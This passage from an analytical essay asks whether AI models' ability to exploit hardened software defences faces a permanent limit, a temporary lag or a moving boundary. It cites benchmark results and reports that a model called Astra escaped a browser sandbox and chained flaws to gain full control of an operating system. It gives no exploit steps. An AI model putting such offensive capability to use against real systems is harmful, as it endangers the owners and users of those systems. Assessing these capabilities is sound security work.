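| Temporary lag | Models catch up | Models soon get past it without help |
| Moving boundary | Models catch up | Models need help until people have worked out and shared a technique |

Recent results make a permanent limit hard to defend. In May 2026, publicly available models almost never escaped V8's sandbox on ExploitBench. By September, OpenAI was reporting a perfect score for Astra. This is the company's own result, on bugs that had been public for some time, so Astra may have learned from published work on them. But it still had to complete the steps that had stopped nearly every other model. The best argument for a permanent limit is probably that models can't learn an undocumented technique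 by reading about it, though they might still discover it by experiment.

OpenAI also claims results beyond ExploitBench. According to SecurityWeek, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox to run commands on the machine, and separately chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, as saying Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". Taken literally, her wording allows for a person guiding some of the steps.

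Lee and Brumley favoured something like the temporary-lag explanation, and expected public models to match Mythos Preview's results soon. However, their test has a fixed set of bugs and defences, so a perfect score shows only that a model can handle those. A defence designed after the test might stop it again.

Calif's account of its M5 exploit is closest to the moving-boundary hypothesis. This hypothesis is too easy to protect from contrary evidence. If a model gets past a new defence alone, someone can always say that the technique was a variation on an old one. A fair test would have to specify beforehand which defence counts as new and what is publicly known about it.

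Even if the boundary does move, experts may not be needed for long each time. Apple spent five years on Memory Integrity Enforcement, while the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview took a few months. If models learn to defeat a new defence within a year of its release, they will be able to attack it unaided for most of the time it is in use. They might also get past it without learning any new technique, by finding a better bug. Calif expects AI systems to find so many bugs that some will inevitably be powerful enough to survive even advanced mitigations.
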